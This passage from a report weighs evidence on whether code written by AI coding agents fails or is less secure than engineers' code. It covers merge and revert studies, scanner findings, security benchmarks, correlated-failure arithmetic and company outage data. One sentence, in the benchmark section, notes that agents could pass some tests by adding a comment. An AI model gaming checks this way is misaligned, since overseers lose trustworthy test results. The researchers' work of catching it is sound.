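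The sign changed because undisclosed agents mostly worked in projects that accept a larger share of all pull requests. People's pull requests were merged 86.2% of the time in those projects, against 75.6% elsewhere. Suppose project A merges 95% of people's changes and 90% of agents' changes, while project B merges 60% and 55%. People send 500 changes to each project, and agents send 900 to A and 100 to B. The agents do worse in both projects, but their overall merge rate is 86.5%, compared with 77.5% for people.

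Kraishan's revert rates pool changes from different projects, so they could hide a similar reversal. The merge rates themselves are a poor measure of faults. Ehsani and colleagues read 600 agent pull requests that projects had not merged. About 38% had received no real attention from a person and 23% duplicated other work, while 17% had failed automated builds or tests.

### Flaws that reviewers and scanners find

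The most unfavourable figures for AI come from CodeRabbit's *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* (2025), which found 10.83 issues per pull request in AI-assisted work and 6.45 in human work. The sample was only 470 pull requests. CodeRabbit sells an AI code-review tool, so it benefits if companies believe that AI-written code needs more checking.

Even if the figures are accurate, they describe an earlier stage than reverts and fixes do, and they include readability issues that would never cause a failure. Longer pull requests can also contain more issues, so differences in length may explain some of the gap.

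Kraishan's study has a result more favourable to agents. It used an automated search for security smells, patterns that often accompany vulnerabilities, in the lines added by 8,933 pull requests in three programming languages. The search found at least one smell in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Agents were less likely to write a password or key directly into the code (0.9% against 2.2%) and less likely to use commands that run text as code (0.2% against 0.8%).

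Claude Code was the exception, with smells in 9.5% of its pull requests. But its pull requests were also much longer, with a median of 495 changed lines against 52 for people. Per line, the differences between each agent and people were negligible. Text patterns can also match harmless lines. While building the search, Kraishan found that one rule had done this, inflating the count in its category about 150-fold. Laboratory and field studies that check for actual vulnerabilities are better evidence on security.

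Barrak and colleagues looked for different flaws, namely signs of wasteful or badly organised infrastructure such as oversized servers. They paired each pull request by an agent with one by a person in the same project, no more than 90 days apart, and analysed 2,645 pairs that configured Amazon's cloud. The agent introduced at least one flaw in 10.4% of the pairs and the person in 10.3%. The odds ratio was 1.02, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.25, so a large difference in either direction is unlikely.

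Whether a pull request introduced a flaw depended much more on the type of work than on whether an agent or a person wrote it. For both agents and people, about 40% of pull requests that created new infrastructure introduced a flaw, compared with under 3% of those that modified existing settings. About a quarter of the flaws that the researchers confirmed by hand had a stated reason, such as a law requiring the company to keep its logs for a year, so not all of them were mistakes.

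### What differs besides the author

These changes were not randomly assigned to agents and people. Developers may give agents the easy jobs and keep the ones that need knowledge of how banks behave. If so, an equal failure rate would overstate the agents' reliability relative to people's. By Ehsani and colleagues' task labels, documentation and tests made up about 21% of Codex's pull requests and 13% of Copilot's, and a documentation change is unlikely to cause a failure such as charging a customer twice.

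Differences in the type of work can also bias the comparison against agents. Khosravani and Mockus report that 43% of AIDev's agent pull requests added features, against 29% of people's, and new features may well be riskier than routine upkeep. They also found that features made up 45% of Devin's classified pull requests but 21% of the commits it made directly, while fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. A comparison of Devin with people therefore depends partly on which of Devin's work the dataset contains.

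Projects differ as much as tasks do, and *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that only 8.3% of the projects in AIDev's smaller collection had pull requests from two or more of the five agents. Ranking the agents therefore largely means ranking them together with the projects that chose them.

A longer change has more places for a fault. In the infrastructure study, the median pull request changed 302 lines for undisclosed agents, 247 for disclosed agents and 71 for people. Counting per line adjusts for length but can favor longer changes. Kraishan found a median of 0.5 follow-up commits per 100 changed lines for Claude Code and 5.3 for people. But Claude Code's pull requests were almost ten times as long, so the number of follow-up commits per pull request was probably about the same.

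Agents' changes also tend to get less checking. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) found that the submitter had also merged the change in 78% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 58% of human ones. In AI research projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI pull requests less often than others, typically by about 8 percentage points. If weaker review lets more faults through, the failure rate after merging overstates how faulty agents' drafts are compared with people's. A company that reviews every change may get better results than these projects did.

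It is hard to correct for this by comparing changes that had more review with changes that had less. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, agent changes with ten times as many review comments and verdicts as others in the same project had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix later. This is presumably because difficult changes attract more discussion and are also more likely to go wrong, not because review caused the faults.

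People who use agents may do more of everything, including fixing bugs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tested this inside one company. Within a week of an AI-labelled pull request, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than after other pull requests. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which earlier bugs should not cause. The difference between the two increases was 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. The test is coarse because it didn't check whether the fix was related to the earlier change, but it shows how a raw count of later fixes could make agents look worse than they are.

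Studies that miss undisclosed agents count some of their work as human, which makes the two groups look more alike. After removing ordinary bots, which mostly update dependencies (the outside code a program relies on), Barrak and colleagues found traces of agents in 12.3% of the pull requests that otherwise looked human. At this level the effect is modest. If people's changes fail 4% of the time and agents' changes 6%, a "human" group with 12.3% agent work would fail about 4.25% of the time. The effect will grow if more agent work goes unmarked, and agents that leave no trace would add to it.

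Hidden use also makes the samples for some agents very unrepresentative. AIDev identifies Claude Code's work only through pull requests, but many developers have it commit directly. For the months that AIDev covers, Khosravani and Mockus found Claude Code's commits in 7,102 projects, while AIDev contains its pull requests from 1,915. AIDev has few figures for Claude Code, and they may not reflect how most people used it.

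### Evidence on newer agents

The two main studies cover work that is now well over a year old. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' data end four months later and show a fall in the share of agents' changes that introduced bugs between the second and third periods of each project's agent use. The agents could have improved, or developers could have learned what to ask for. But bugs in later changes also had less time to be found before the data ended.

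Barrak and colleagues have the most recent data. Before May 2025, agents in their records opened fewer than 100 infrastructure pull requests a month. In May 2026 they opened 8,057, so nearly all of the agent work in the study is newer than most of AIDev's. The study found that agents and people matched closely on design flaws, which is some evidence about later agents. But it didn't follow the changes after merging, so it can't show how many broke something.

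Agents' failure rates could have risen or fallen since then. The models behind them have improved, which should reduce faults in any given task, but people may have responded by giving agents harder tasks and checking their work less. A company that used AIDev's figures to decide whether to trust a current agent would be relying on data from Devin's early months and Codex's first summer. It would probably learn more from a few hundred recent changes to its own projects, as long as it counted agents' and engineers' failures in the same way.

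## Is code written by AI less secure than code written by people?

Revert rates and counts of follow-up fixes miss most vulnerabilities, because code with a security hole usually still works. Suppose the shop adds a page where customers download their receipts. Customers request a file by name and get it, the tests pass, and nobody has a reason to undo the change. But if the page accepts any file name, an attacker can request the file that holds the shop's passwords. To learn whether AI makes such mistakes more often than people do, researchers have to search for them, and the results depend a good deal on how they search.

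### Warnings and working attacks

Security researchers sort vulnerabilities with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of mistake maintained by the non-profit MITRE. The receipt page has CWE-22, path traversal, in which an attacker uses a crafted file name to reach files outside the intended folder. In CWE-78, command injection, text from a user ends up inside a command that the computer runs. Two faults can share a CWE number even if one exposes a logo and the other a customer database.

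A quick way to look for weaknesses is to use a scanner such as Semgrep, which searches source code for risky patterns without running it. A scanner might flag the receipt page because it opens a file whose name comes from the user. But it might flag the same line even if an earlier check rejects every name except those of the customer's own receipts, so a finding doesn't prove that the code has a weakness.

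The other way is to attack the running program, for example by asking for the password file and checking whether the program returns it. A successful attack proves that the vulnerability exists. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) points out that a failed attack proves much less, because no set of tests can include every possible attack.

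### Early experiments

The best-known early figure comes from *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), in which Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot, then a tool that completed code as a programmer typed, 89 programming scenarios. About 40% of the code it produced was vulnerable. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) still cites this result. But the result doesn't show whether AI is worse than people, because no people attempted the same scenarios. It also doesn't apply to everyday code, most of which carries less risk than these scenarios, where a common weakness was an easy mistake to make.

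Two user studies from 2023 compared people working with and without an AI assistant, and their results partly conflict. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related tasks such as encrypting a message. Those with an assistant wrote less secure code and, according to *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), felt more confident about its security. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval and colleagues asked 58 students to write a shopping-list program in C. Those with an assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without one.

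The tasks may explain much of the difference. Choosing an outdated encryption method is enough to create a vulnerability, while writing a shopping list program offers fewer chances to make that kind of mistake. Both studies were small, and both tested people writing programs with an assistant's suggestions, so they provide little evidence about agents that write an entire code change.

### Half a million functions

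Cotroneo and colleagues made a much larger comparison. They started with 285,249 Python functions and 221,795 Java functions that people had written for about 17,000 public projects on GitHub. A function is a named piece of a program that does one job. Each function came with a short description, and three AI models wrote their own versions from it. The researchers then ran scanners on both the human and the AI code.

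*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) extended the work to 280,518 C functions. The table gives the share of functions with at least one security finding.

| Who wrote the function | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6% | 3.0% | 8.9% |
| OpenAI's model | 8.0% | 8.2% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 8.0% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.7% | 6.1% | 6.7% |

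In Python and Java, code written by people had the lowest rate of security weaknesses. The types of weakness also differed. ChatGPT's Python code had 13,419 findings of command injection, compared with 2,243 in people's code. About half of the findings in people's Python code concerned failure to check for unusual conditions. In DeepSeek-Coder's Java code, 62% of the findings were of two types: writing sensitive information to logs and leaving debugging code in.

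The pattern was different for ordinary defects, which the scanners found in 55% of people's Python functions and only 39% of ChatGPT's. People's code had more tangled logic and more shortcuts around a project's conventions, some of them intentional, whereas the models' code often declared inputs it never used. An agent could therefore match the human rate of ordinary defects and still write less secure code than people do.

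The models' functions were also about half as long as those written by people. Per 1,000 lines of Python, the published averages give roughly 7 security findings for people and 20 for ChatGPT, a wider gap than the one per function. But Improta and colleagues suspect that the AI versions were shorter because they left out error handling and unusual cases. Leaving those out shortens a function without removing its risky line, which may be the line that performs the function's main task.

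In C, people's code had the most high-severity findings, which are patterns that Semgrep rates as risky whatever the surrounding code. It had 13,565, compared with 5,941 for OpenAI's model, 6,580 for Qwen and 11,491 for DeepSeek. Most were buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for the data. But people's C functions were about twice as long as those of OpenAI's model and nearly four times as long as DeepSeek's. Per 1,000 lines, there were about 1.8 findings for people, 1.5 for OpenAI's model, 1.9 for Qwen and 5.8 for DeepSeek. Qwen's figures are also lower because 16% of its C functions were empty or unreadable, and a scanner finds nothing in those.

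Comparing isolated functions leaves out much of what makes code safe or unsafe. A person who wrote a function for a real project may have known that another part of the program had already checked its input, while the models had only the description. The AI versions were also untested first drafts, whereas the human functions were already part of public projects. Part of the gap may therefore come from comparing human and AI code at different stages of development.

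The models were also old. The ChatGPT used for Python and Java was GPT-3.5 from April 2023. Improta and colleagues later gave 600 of the tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. Claude's functions were nearly as long as people's, and Semgrep flagged 30.2% of them, compared with 22.7% of people's. The gap was clear in Python (28.0% against 15.5%), borderline in C, and small enough in Java to be due to chance. Python was also the only language in which high-severity findings were significantly more common in Claude's code. These results probably overstate the usual gap, because the researchers had picked tasks on which at least two of the older models did badly, and Claude often made the same types of mistake.

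A smaller study also had mixed results. *Human vs AI* (Lee, Ju and colleagues, 2026) compared C code from 113 questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow with answers to the same questions by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It counted uses of functions that are easy to misuse, such as one that copies text without checking whether it fits. A larger share of people's uses were misuses (54%), but the models used these functions more often, so AI code was more likely to contain a misuse than human code of the same length.

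### Tests of current models

Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding security flaws, has tested more than 100 AI models on whether the code they write avoids a known weakness. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* gives an average pass rate of 56%, up from 55% in its first report. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, at 68%, while six of the eleven newly tested models scored between 50% and 53%.

These are a vendor's figures, and they depend heavily on which weaknesses the test includes. Models passed 87% of the tasks on encryption methods and 83% of those on SQL injection, in which a user's text changes a database query. They passed only 15% on cross-site scripting, where an attacker's code runs in another visitor's browser, and 12% on log injection, where an attacker forges log entries. Testing only the first two weaknesses would have given a pass rate of about 85%, and testing only the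 last two would have given about 14%. The average also gives a weak model as much weight as the one most programmers use.

Other tests require code to be both correct and secure, because a program that does nothing is secure. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built 186 tasks from features in which programmers had left a vulnerability and later fixed it. The best agent, using Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote working code for 57% of the tasks, but code that both worked and was secure for only 11.8%.

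*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability became three tasks: filling in a missing function, writing a whole file and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The instructions described what the code should do without mentioning security. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and ran attacks against it. Wu and colleagues had to rewrite many tests from an earlier collection, because some only read the source code, and an agent could pass them by adding the right comment.

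The six agents produced working code for 74% to 91% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that both worked and was secure, at 25.1%, and the others ranged from 16.4% to 24.7%. Agents did best at avoiding memory errors, which careful programming is enough to prevent. They almost never stopped a program from revealing data it should withhold, because that requires deciding who may see which data, and the instructions didn't specify this.

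These rates are poor, but they don't show that agents write less secure code than people, because neither study had other programmers do the same tasks. Comparing the agents with the original programmers would be unfair, since both groups of researchers chose tasks where the original code was vulnerable. The original programmers would score zero, so even 11.8% would beat them. Wu and colleagues also favoured difficult vulnerabilities, so 25.1% isn't an estimate of how much ordinary agent-written code is secure.

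Instructions can make a large difference. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, with little loss of working code. Two other models gained 16 to 17 percentage points, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), telling Claude Opus 4.5 which weaknesses the tests would check raised its rate on another benchmark from 56.1% to 68.6%. When Zhao and colleagues gave older models similar instructions, their code became more secure but worked less often.

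A company comparing an agent with its engineers therefore has to decide what to tell each of them. Engineers may have had security training and know the company's rules, even if nobody repeats them with every task. An agent that hasn't been given those rules is at a disadvantage that the company could easily remove.

### Findings in real projects

Baumann and colleagues studied almost 18,000 sessions in which developers on more than 700 public projects worked with coding agents. They ran Semgrep before and after each commit to see which findings the commit added or removed.

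| Who wrote the committed code | Findings added per 1,000 lines | Findings removed per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Person only | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Person and agent | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Agent (over 99% of lines) | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Agent-written code added security findings at nearly four times the rate of code that people wrote alone. Code that people and agents wrote together added them at close to the human rate. This suggests that the difference may depend on how closely a person is involved, but the kinds of work that developers leave entirely to an agent may also differ.

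The size of the gap is doubtful. Across all three groups, commits added 0.13 findings per 1,000 lines. If that figure pools all the lines, agent-written commits supplied at most about 6% of them, despite coming from 41% of sessions, so the other commits must have been far larger. Those commits may have included data files or other material that nobody typed, which would make the human rate look lower than it is. The developers were also early users of one logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions came from that tool's own project.

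Leaked credentials are easier to recognise than most vulnerabilities. Programs use passwords and keys to access other services, and anyone who can read a public project can copy a key left in its code. GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting such leaks, reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) a leak rate of 3.2% for commits made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% for all public commits on GitHub in 2025.

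The second group includes commits made with AI, so it isn't a human baseline. The two groups probably also contain different kinds of work. A new program that connects to several AI services needs several keys, and developers may be especially likely to build such programs with Claude Code. GitGuardian cautions that developers still decide what to accept and publish. By contrast, Kraishan's search of pull requests found fewer passwords and keys in agents' changes than in people's.

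GitGuardian counted 28.65 million newly leaked credentials in 2025, 34% more than the year before. The number of public commits rose 43%, so leaks per commit fell by about 6% in a year when AI coding spread quickly. However, the total matters more than the rate to someone whose bank details can be reached with one of those credentials.

### Why a count of flaws can mislead

The shop's double charge happened only when the bank responded late, so the harm depended on how often that occurred. But an attacker can deliberately create the conditions that trigger a vulnerability. A fault that affects one request in a billion may never trouble an ordinary customer, but someone who knows about it can send that request every time.

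Counting vulnerabilities can also mislead because attackers can choose which flaw to use. Suppose that in one year the engineers' changes contain 20 vulnerabilities that each reveal which version of a program the shop runs, while the agent's contain one that lets anyone download the customer database. By count, the agent is 20 times as secure. Attackers sometimes combine minor flaws, but most would use the agent's flaw to download the database.

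Halving the number of flaws in a program may not halve the risk of a break-in, even if the flaws are equally serious. If an attacker has a 30% chance of finding each flaw, independently of the others, a program with ten flaws has a 97% chance of a break-in, and one with five still has an 83% chance. An agent that made half as many security mistakes as people could meet a standard that sounds strict while giving customers only slightly more protection.

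The damage is also harder to undo. Rolling back a faulty payment service stops the double charges, and the shop can refund them, but fixing a security flaw doesn't bring back stolen data. Deleting a leaked key from the code doesn't make it secret again, because the old version stays in the project's history. Someone has to cancel the key, which often doesn't happen. GitGuardian retested credentials that had worked in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

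If a model writes the same unsafe line in thousands of projects, attacks become easier because an attacker can search public code for that line and reuse one attack. Some evidence suggests that AI code is repetitive in this way. In Cotroneo and colleagues' Python data, ChatGPT's code had over 50% more findings than people's code but the same number of weakness types. After masking fixed values and names, Improta and colleagues found that every model's code was more predictable than people's.

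Agents also copy security flaws from existing code. Sun and colleagues removed a piece of code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to write the missing part. They used 20 pairs of tasks that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was safe. Across five models, the share of secure solutions was on average 35 percentage points lower when the similar code was unsafe. For GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 91% to 42%. Warning the agents not to copy bugs reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

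People copy from neighbouring code too, and Sun and colleagues didn't test how often they do. Defenders can search for a repeated flaw and may be able to correct it everywhere at once. Still, an attacker probably gains more from one serious vulnerability repeated across a hundred companies than from a hundred different ones that each take separate work to find. These studies measured flaws rather than break-ins, so they don't show how much attackers already benefit.

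### AI that finds and fixes flaws

People who are less worried about these results reply that AI can also find vulnerabilities, and that an agent could check its own work before anyone deploys it. Sun and colleagues' results give this some support. When agents were asked to review code in which they had just left a vulnerability, they identified it in 69.9% of cases. At that rate, if an agent wrote 50 vulnerable changes and corrected every flaw it recognised, about 15 would remain.

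Adding a second model could produce working, secure code for more tasks. The best agent in Wu and colleagues' benchmark did so for 113 of the 450 tasks, but at least one of the six agents succeeded on 198. A company would still need a way to tell which version was secure, and all six agents failed on the other 252 tasks.

The evidence on agents working without such a review is less reassuring. In Baumann and colleagues' data, agent-written commits removed 0.08 findings per 1,000 lines, twice the human rate of 0.04, but they added about six for each one they removed, while people added three. An engineer who has struggled to fix a vulnerability will probably remember it for a while, but *PRECEPT* (2026) reports that agents that fix one often introduce the same type again in later sessions, even when they have published rules for secure coding.

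Better flaw-finding also doesn't by itself show that an agent meets the human baseline. The shop can use the same AI reviewer on its engineers' changes, where it would presumably catch many vulnerabilities too. The reviewer narrows the gap between the agent and the engineers only if it catches a larger share of the agent's flaws than of the engineers'.

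## Does an equal error rate mean equal harm?

Suppose the invented shop has measured everything fairly and found that its agent's changes fail exactly as often as its engineers' changes. Customers could still come off worse with the agent, because the harm they suffer also depends on how many changes the shop makes and how bad each failure is. Over a month:

expected harm = number of changes × failure rate × average severity

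Severity is how much harm one failure does. The shop can measure it in customers affected, money lost or hours of repair, as long as it uses the same unit for the agent and the engineers. Parity limits the failure rate but not the other two numbers.

### Three times as many changes

Say the shop has grown, and its engineers now deploy 1,000 changes a month. At a 5% failure rate, 50 fail. If each failure takes 2 hours to repair, the team spends 100 hours a month on repairs. Then an agent takes over the work, each change takes less effort, and the shop deploys 3,000 a month.

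| Situation | Changes | Failure rate | Failures | Hours per repair | Total repair hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Agent at the human rate | 3,000 | 5% | 150 | 2 | 300 |
| Agent at the human rate, slower repairs | 3,000 | 5% | 150 | 3 | 450 |
| Agent, failures held at 50 | 3,000 | 1.67% | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Agent, slower repairs, total hours held at 100 | 3,000 | 1.11% | 33 | 3 | 100 |

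At the human error rate, the number of failures triples. To keep it at 50, the agent would have to fail a third as often as the engineers did. Repairs may also take longer, because the engineer on duty has to understand code that no colleague wrote. If each repair takes 3 hours, the agent's failure rate has to fall to 1.11% to keep the team's total repair time at 100 hours.

Growth on this scale happens. In *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up*, Smith (2026) reports 7.38 billion commits on GitHub in September 2026, more than five times the previous year's figure. Many commits never reach customers, so deployments have probably grown less.

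People who favour parity reply that the harm per useful change hasn't risen. A railway that triples its trains can have three times as many late ones without becoming less punctual. Three times as many failures may be acceptable if the shop's customers also get three times as many improvements.

When an agent makes more changes than human engineers at the same error rate, whether the extra changes pay depends partly on their value. Suppose a shop's engineers would make 1,000 changes a month, its agent makes 3,000, and 5% fail in either case. If an average failure costs $2,000 in refunds, repairs and lost sales, each change has an expected cost of $100. The first 1,000 changes are worth $500 each because the engineers picked the most useful work. The other 2,000, which nobody had thought worth an engineer's time, are worth $60 each. The shop therefore loses $40 on every extra change, or $80,000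 a month. The extra changes would pay only if fewer than 3% of them failed. If they were worth $150 each, they would pay at the human error rate.

Harm per change is therefore the right measure when the agent replaces changes that people would have made anyway, or when the benefit of each extra change exceeds its expected harm. Total harm is the better measure when the capacity to absorb failures doesn't grow with the number of changes. If the shop has promised its business customers 99.9% uptime, its service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, however many improvements it makes. The total also matters more when the benefits and failures go to different people. For example, a customer whom the shop has double-charged three times this year may have gained little from the successful changes in between.

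Harm can also grow faster than volume. If failures begin at random times and each takes 2 hours to repair, a shop with 50 failures a month will have two or more open at once for about 6 hours a month. With 150 failures, that rises to about 48 hours. If only one engineer is on duty, the second failure has to wait and becomes more severe. The formula understates this harm unless the shop measures average severity again after volume grows.

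A large volume of code changes can do harm even when none of them is faulty. *GitHub's August Outages Show Growth Is Outpacing Infrastructure* (Smith, 2026) links five outages in one month to growth in Copilot and in Actions, GitHub's service for automated testing and deployment. A team that deploys through GitHub may be unable to release an urgent fix during such an outage, whoever wrote the faulty code.

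### Failures that come together

The formula gives an average, and two shops with the same average can have very different results in a given month, depending on whether their failures are independent or correlated. Errors tend to occur together when the same model, or similar ones, made many of the changes.

Suppose each of N changes fails with probability p. The variance (the usual measure of spread) for a single change is p(1−p), and if the changes fail independently, the variance of the total count is N times that. If every pair of changes has a correlation of r, where 0 means their failures are unrelated and 1 means they always fail together, the N(N−1) ordered pairs each add another r × p(1−p). Altogether:

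variance of the failure count = Np(1−p) × [1 + (N−1)r]

If a shop makes 1,000 changes a month at a 5% failure rate and failures are independent, the number of failures has a variance of 47.5 and a standard deviation of about 7. The shop would expect 50 failures and would usually see between 36 and 64. If r is only 0.01, the average is still 50, but the variance is 11 times as large and the standard deviation is about 23, so a month with 90 failures is no longer strange. Under the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated counts, about 3% of months would have 100 failures or more, which would practically never happen if failures were independent.

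Even a correlation of 0.01 matters across 1,000 changes, because they form almost half a million pairs. A correlation that small could easily arise. For example, if the agent's failure rate were 2.8% in half of all months and 7.2% in the other half, perhaps because its maker kept updating the model, r would be 0.01.

Engineers' failures are correlated too, because they work to the same deadlines and read the same out-of-date instructions. The fair baseline for the agent's r is therefore the engineers' r, not zero. Agents and engineers probably differ more in how correlated their failures are across companies. Engineers at a thousand companies have little in common on a given day, whereas one update to a popular model can reach all thousand companies that day.

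Correlated failures don't average out over many changes the way independent ones do. A million changes with a 5% failure rate should produce 50,000 failures on average. The standard deviation is about 218 failures (0.4% of the average) if they are independent, but about 21,800 (44%) if the correlation r between any two changes failing is 0.01. Customers can shop elsewhere when one payment service is down, but not when most are down together, even if each service fails no more often than before.

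### How often do models make the same mistakes?

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a second set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

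Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People who got a question wrong would also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a legal question gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time, often because one option looked attractive. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

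Two studies tested code. In one, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, then compared which tests each program failed. On ordinary inputs, an average of 65.9% of pairs of programs failed the same tests significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent. The share rose to 71.8% on edge cases, which are inputs at the limits of what a program must handle. If the shop's agent overlooks a slow bank once, it may well do so every time.

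Taking a majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. That is less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the gain was only about a quarter of what was possible, which is a problem for companies that rely on one model, as many presumably do. Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models' failures were more distinct from those of other models, which seems to contradict Kim and colleagues. But the two groups measured different things (failed tests and chosen answers), and several of the models in the coding study were small or old.

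*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment with agents in place of people. In the original, Knight and Leveson had 27 students work separately from the same specification to write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students' programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Ron and colleagues gave the specification to agents from five systems, using 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed a first screening.

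They ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs. On 429 inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 if the failures had been independent. Most of the failures came from one geometric mistake. The specification asks for the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Switching language or agent did little to avoid this mistake. The published counts imply that on at least 399 of the 429 inputs, two or more programs failed in each of the three languages.

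Still, 27 of the 48 programs had no failures, and a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The 1986 result also shows that shared mistakes aren't unique to AI. In both experiments, these mistakes clustered in the difficult geometry, so some of the correlation comes from the task.

These results can't go straight into the variance formula because they measure how often models fail at the same task, while a shop's 1,000 changes are all different tasks, which probably have less in common. A shop could estimate r from how much its own monthly failure counts vary, but it would need several years of counts for any precision, and by then it would be using a different model.

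### What companies have seen so far

Company-wide figures cover everything at once, including volume, repairs and the changes people make with AI tools. They reflect the harm to customers more closely than comparisons of individual pull requests do, but they make it harder to tell what AI caused.

DORA's 2025 survey linked AI use to less stable delivery. Unlike the previous year's survey, it also linked AI use to higher throughput, meaning that teams deliver more changes (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*). Harvey and DeBellis argue that a larger volume of changes exposes weak testing and slow feedback. If so, the number of changes affects the failure rate. DORA's measures of instability are shares of changes or deployments, so tripling the volume at a constant failure rate wouldn't raise them. For the extra volume to explain the instability, it would have to make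 each change riskier, perhaps by overloading the people and tests that check it.

The survey can't establish that AI was the cause. Teams whose systems already had problems may have adopted AI to help, and most respondents in 2025 were using assistants rather than agents.

Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering work, analysed two years of records from 22,000 developers for its *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026). It compared each team's two quarters of least AI use to its two quarters of most AI use. Incidents per pull request were 242.7% higher in the quarters with the most AI use, which Faros describes as more than a tripling of the risk that a merged change causes an incident.

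That figure doesn't fit with two others in the report, a 57.9% rise in monthly incidents and a 16.2% rise in merged pull requests per developer. If incidents per pull request had more than tripled while incidents rose by only 58%, the number of pull requests would have fallen by more than half. The figures probably come from different sets of teams, since Faros reported each measure for which at least six companies had data. Dividing the rise in monthly incidents by the rise in pull requests gives an increase of about 36% per pull request, assuming the number of developers stayed the same. The average pull request also grew by 51%, so incidents per changed line may have fallen slightly. The results for bugs are more consistent, with 54% more per developer and 28.7% more per pull request.

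A rise of about a third in bugs or incidents per pull request would still matter to customers. But other things changed over those two years, possibly including how closely teams tracked incidents. Faros also found that agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests without a human initiating the work, so this is mainly evidence about people who use AI tools.

Faros and DORA disagree about whether good engineering protects a team. DORA concluded that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses, while Faros found the same deterioration in teams that had performed well before AI. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* attributes the difference to method, because surveys capture how developers feel while Faros' records capture what their systems produce. That is only partly fair to DORA, which also asks respondents to estimate their failure rates.

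Figures from CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for other companies, first got worse and then improved. In February, CircleCI (2026) reported that only 70.8% of runs on the main branch (a project's shared copy of the code) succeeded, the lowest share in more than five years. The typical team took 72 minutes to get a broken main branch working again, 13% longer than the year before. The company blamed AI-generated code in the heading above these figures, but they cover all runs, whether people or AI wrote the code.

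*5 takeaways from the State of Software Delivery Q2 Pulse report* (Schmitt, 2026) reports that the success rate had reached 76.7% by March, still below the mid-80s of 2023 and 2024. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) describes a further recovery in data from August, with main branches working again sooner after a failure. Over roughly the same months, agents' share of GitHub pull requests more than doubled, according to Rojas. If AI-written code simply broke more often, success rates should have kept falling. Better models, more testing before the code reaches CircleCI, or teams' growing experience could explain the recovery.

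A failed run isn't necessarily harmful either. It often means that a test worked as intended and caught a fault before it reached customers, though the team loses an hour. The August data also suggest that much of the extra code hasn't reached customers. Since the first quarter, daily activity had grown by 40% on feature branches, where developers prepare changes, but by only 17% on main branches.

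InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that AI-assisted development more than doubled the number of changes Spotify merged each month. The company responded by reviewing its quality and reliability controls, including its testing and its ability to roll changes back. With twice as many changes, Spotify would have to halve its failure rate to keep the number of failures the same. It therefore had reason to strengthen its controls even if AI-written code was as good as its engineers' own, and the increase in volume isn't evidence that it was worse.

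### Amazon's disputed outages

Single outages, like company-wide trends, can be hard to attribute. Amazon's were, even though the tool was named and the sequence of events was known.

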